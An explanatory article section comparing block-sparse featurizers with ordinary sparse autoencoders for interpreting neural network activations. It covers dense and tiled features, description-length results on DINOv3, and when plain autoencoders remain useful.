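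Tiling can also make a dense feature look sparse. If the circular feature were present on every token and all orientations were equally common, each of the 12 latents would be active on 8.3% of tokens. None would count as dense, although together they would represent a feature that is always present.

#### Comparison with ordinary autoencoders

On artificial data built from known curves, circles, spheres and other shapes, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each feature's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The data satisfied the block method's assumptions, so the test shows that the method can recover such features but doesn't show that networks have them.

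The same test also shows the difference between adding features and choosing between them. A mixture of factor analysers, another method with multidimensional units, models each activation as coming from a single unit. This method explained 38% of the variance on the test data, where several features are present at once. Adding the units' contributions instead of averaging them raised the figure to 88%.

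Fel and colleagues tested real activations from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Larger blocks would have an advantage on reconstruction error alone, so they compared the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The total includes the list of active units, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to store the dictionary. At 20% error, blocks with two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tested.

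Most of this advantage comes from listing fewer units. Choosing 8 of 8,192 blocks takes about 89 bits. If each block has four directions, choosing the same 32 directions individually takes about 362 bits. Blocks save bits only if the four directions in a block tend to be needed together.

They also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured the stable rank of their coordinates. The average levelled off between two and four, which they interpret as the typical number of dimensions of a concept in DINOv3. But a block containing three unrelated rare features would also have a stable rank of about three. In the examples they show, the points form connected clouds, whereas unrelated features would produce separate spikes, so those blocks probably do not combine unrelated features. Other blocks might, and that could affect the average over the whole dictionary.

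One block in the image classifier InceptionV1 covered the full circle of curve orientations, while individual neurons and ordinary latents each covered only a slice. However, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that curved features are still split across several blocks. It proposes using blocks of different sizes and a different rule for choosing the active blocks, called Tournament Top-K.

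#### Whether a block can be dense

Block-Sparse Featurizers have no always-present part. Their assumption is close to the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few regions. A block can still fire on every token, as an ordinary latent can. A four-dimensional dense signal would then take one place in the sparsity budget instead of up to four.

The theory behind the method shows how to add an always-present part. Fel and colleagues derive the penalty for switching on a block from the probability $\pi$ that it is on:

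$$\lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, V\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $V$ is the volume of the region the coordinates can occupy. They use the same $\pi$ for every block. For a block that is on 99% of the time instead of 1%, the appropriate penalty is lower by about $9.2\,\sigma^2$. A dictionary with a separate $\pi$ for each block could therefore contain both dense and sparse blocks, and training could determine which are which.

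One block in DINOv3 may be dense. The length of its coordinate vector followed the brightness of rendered objects as researchers moved an artificial sun around them. Every visible patch has some brightness, so the network could use this block on most patches. Measuring how often the block activates on ordinary photographs would show whether it does.

### The case for plain autoencoders

Ordinary sparse autoencoders are still useful, mainly because they are simple. Each latent has one direction and one number, so researchers can list the texts that activate it most, check which words it promotes and strengthen it during generation. A block's length shows whether a concept is present, but its individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, so Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, apply principal component analysis to each block before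 interpreting it. They grant that the straight-line assumption has taken autoencoders quite far, and they consider block sparsity unlikely to be right everywhere. Their tests on real networks cover only vision and image-generation models.

Temporal Feature Analysis uses an ordinary sparse code for its novel part, and that code explains most of the variance. On inspection, the sparse code's latents were about as readable as Gemma Scope's, with clear examples for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang. The predictive code adds information about context, but researchers interpret it mostly through similarity maps and plots of whole texts. It does not yet have a list of parts that they can name and change one at a time.

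A plain autoencoder can also represent some of the missing structure without being retrained. A pair of opposed latents covers a dense line, and a group of tiled latents covers a curve. Fel and colleagues note that researchers can regroup these latents after training, though this requires extra computation. Researchers can then decide case by case whether several latents belong together, instead of fixing a block size or the rank of a dense branch in advance.

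Regrouping latents cannot recover variation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, such as a signal that the penalty has reduced to 1% of its squared length. Researchers who use plain autoencoders to study a behaviour should therefore check whether the behaviour survives when they replace the activations with the reconstruction, and whether they can still predict it from the reconstruction error.
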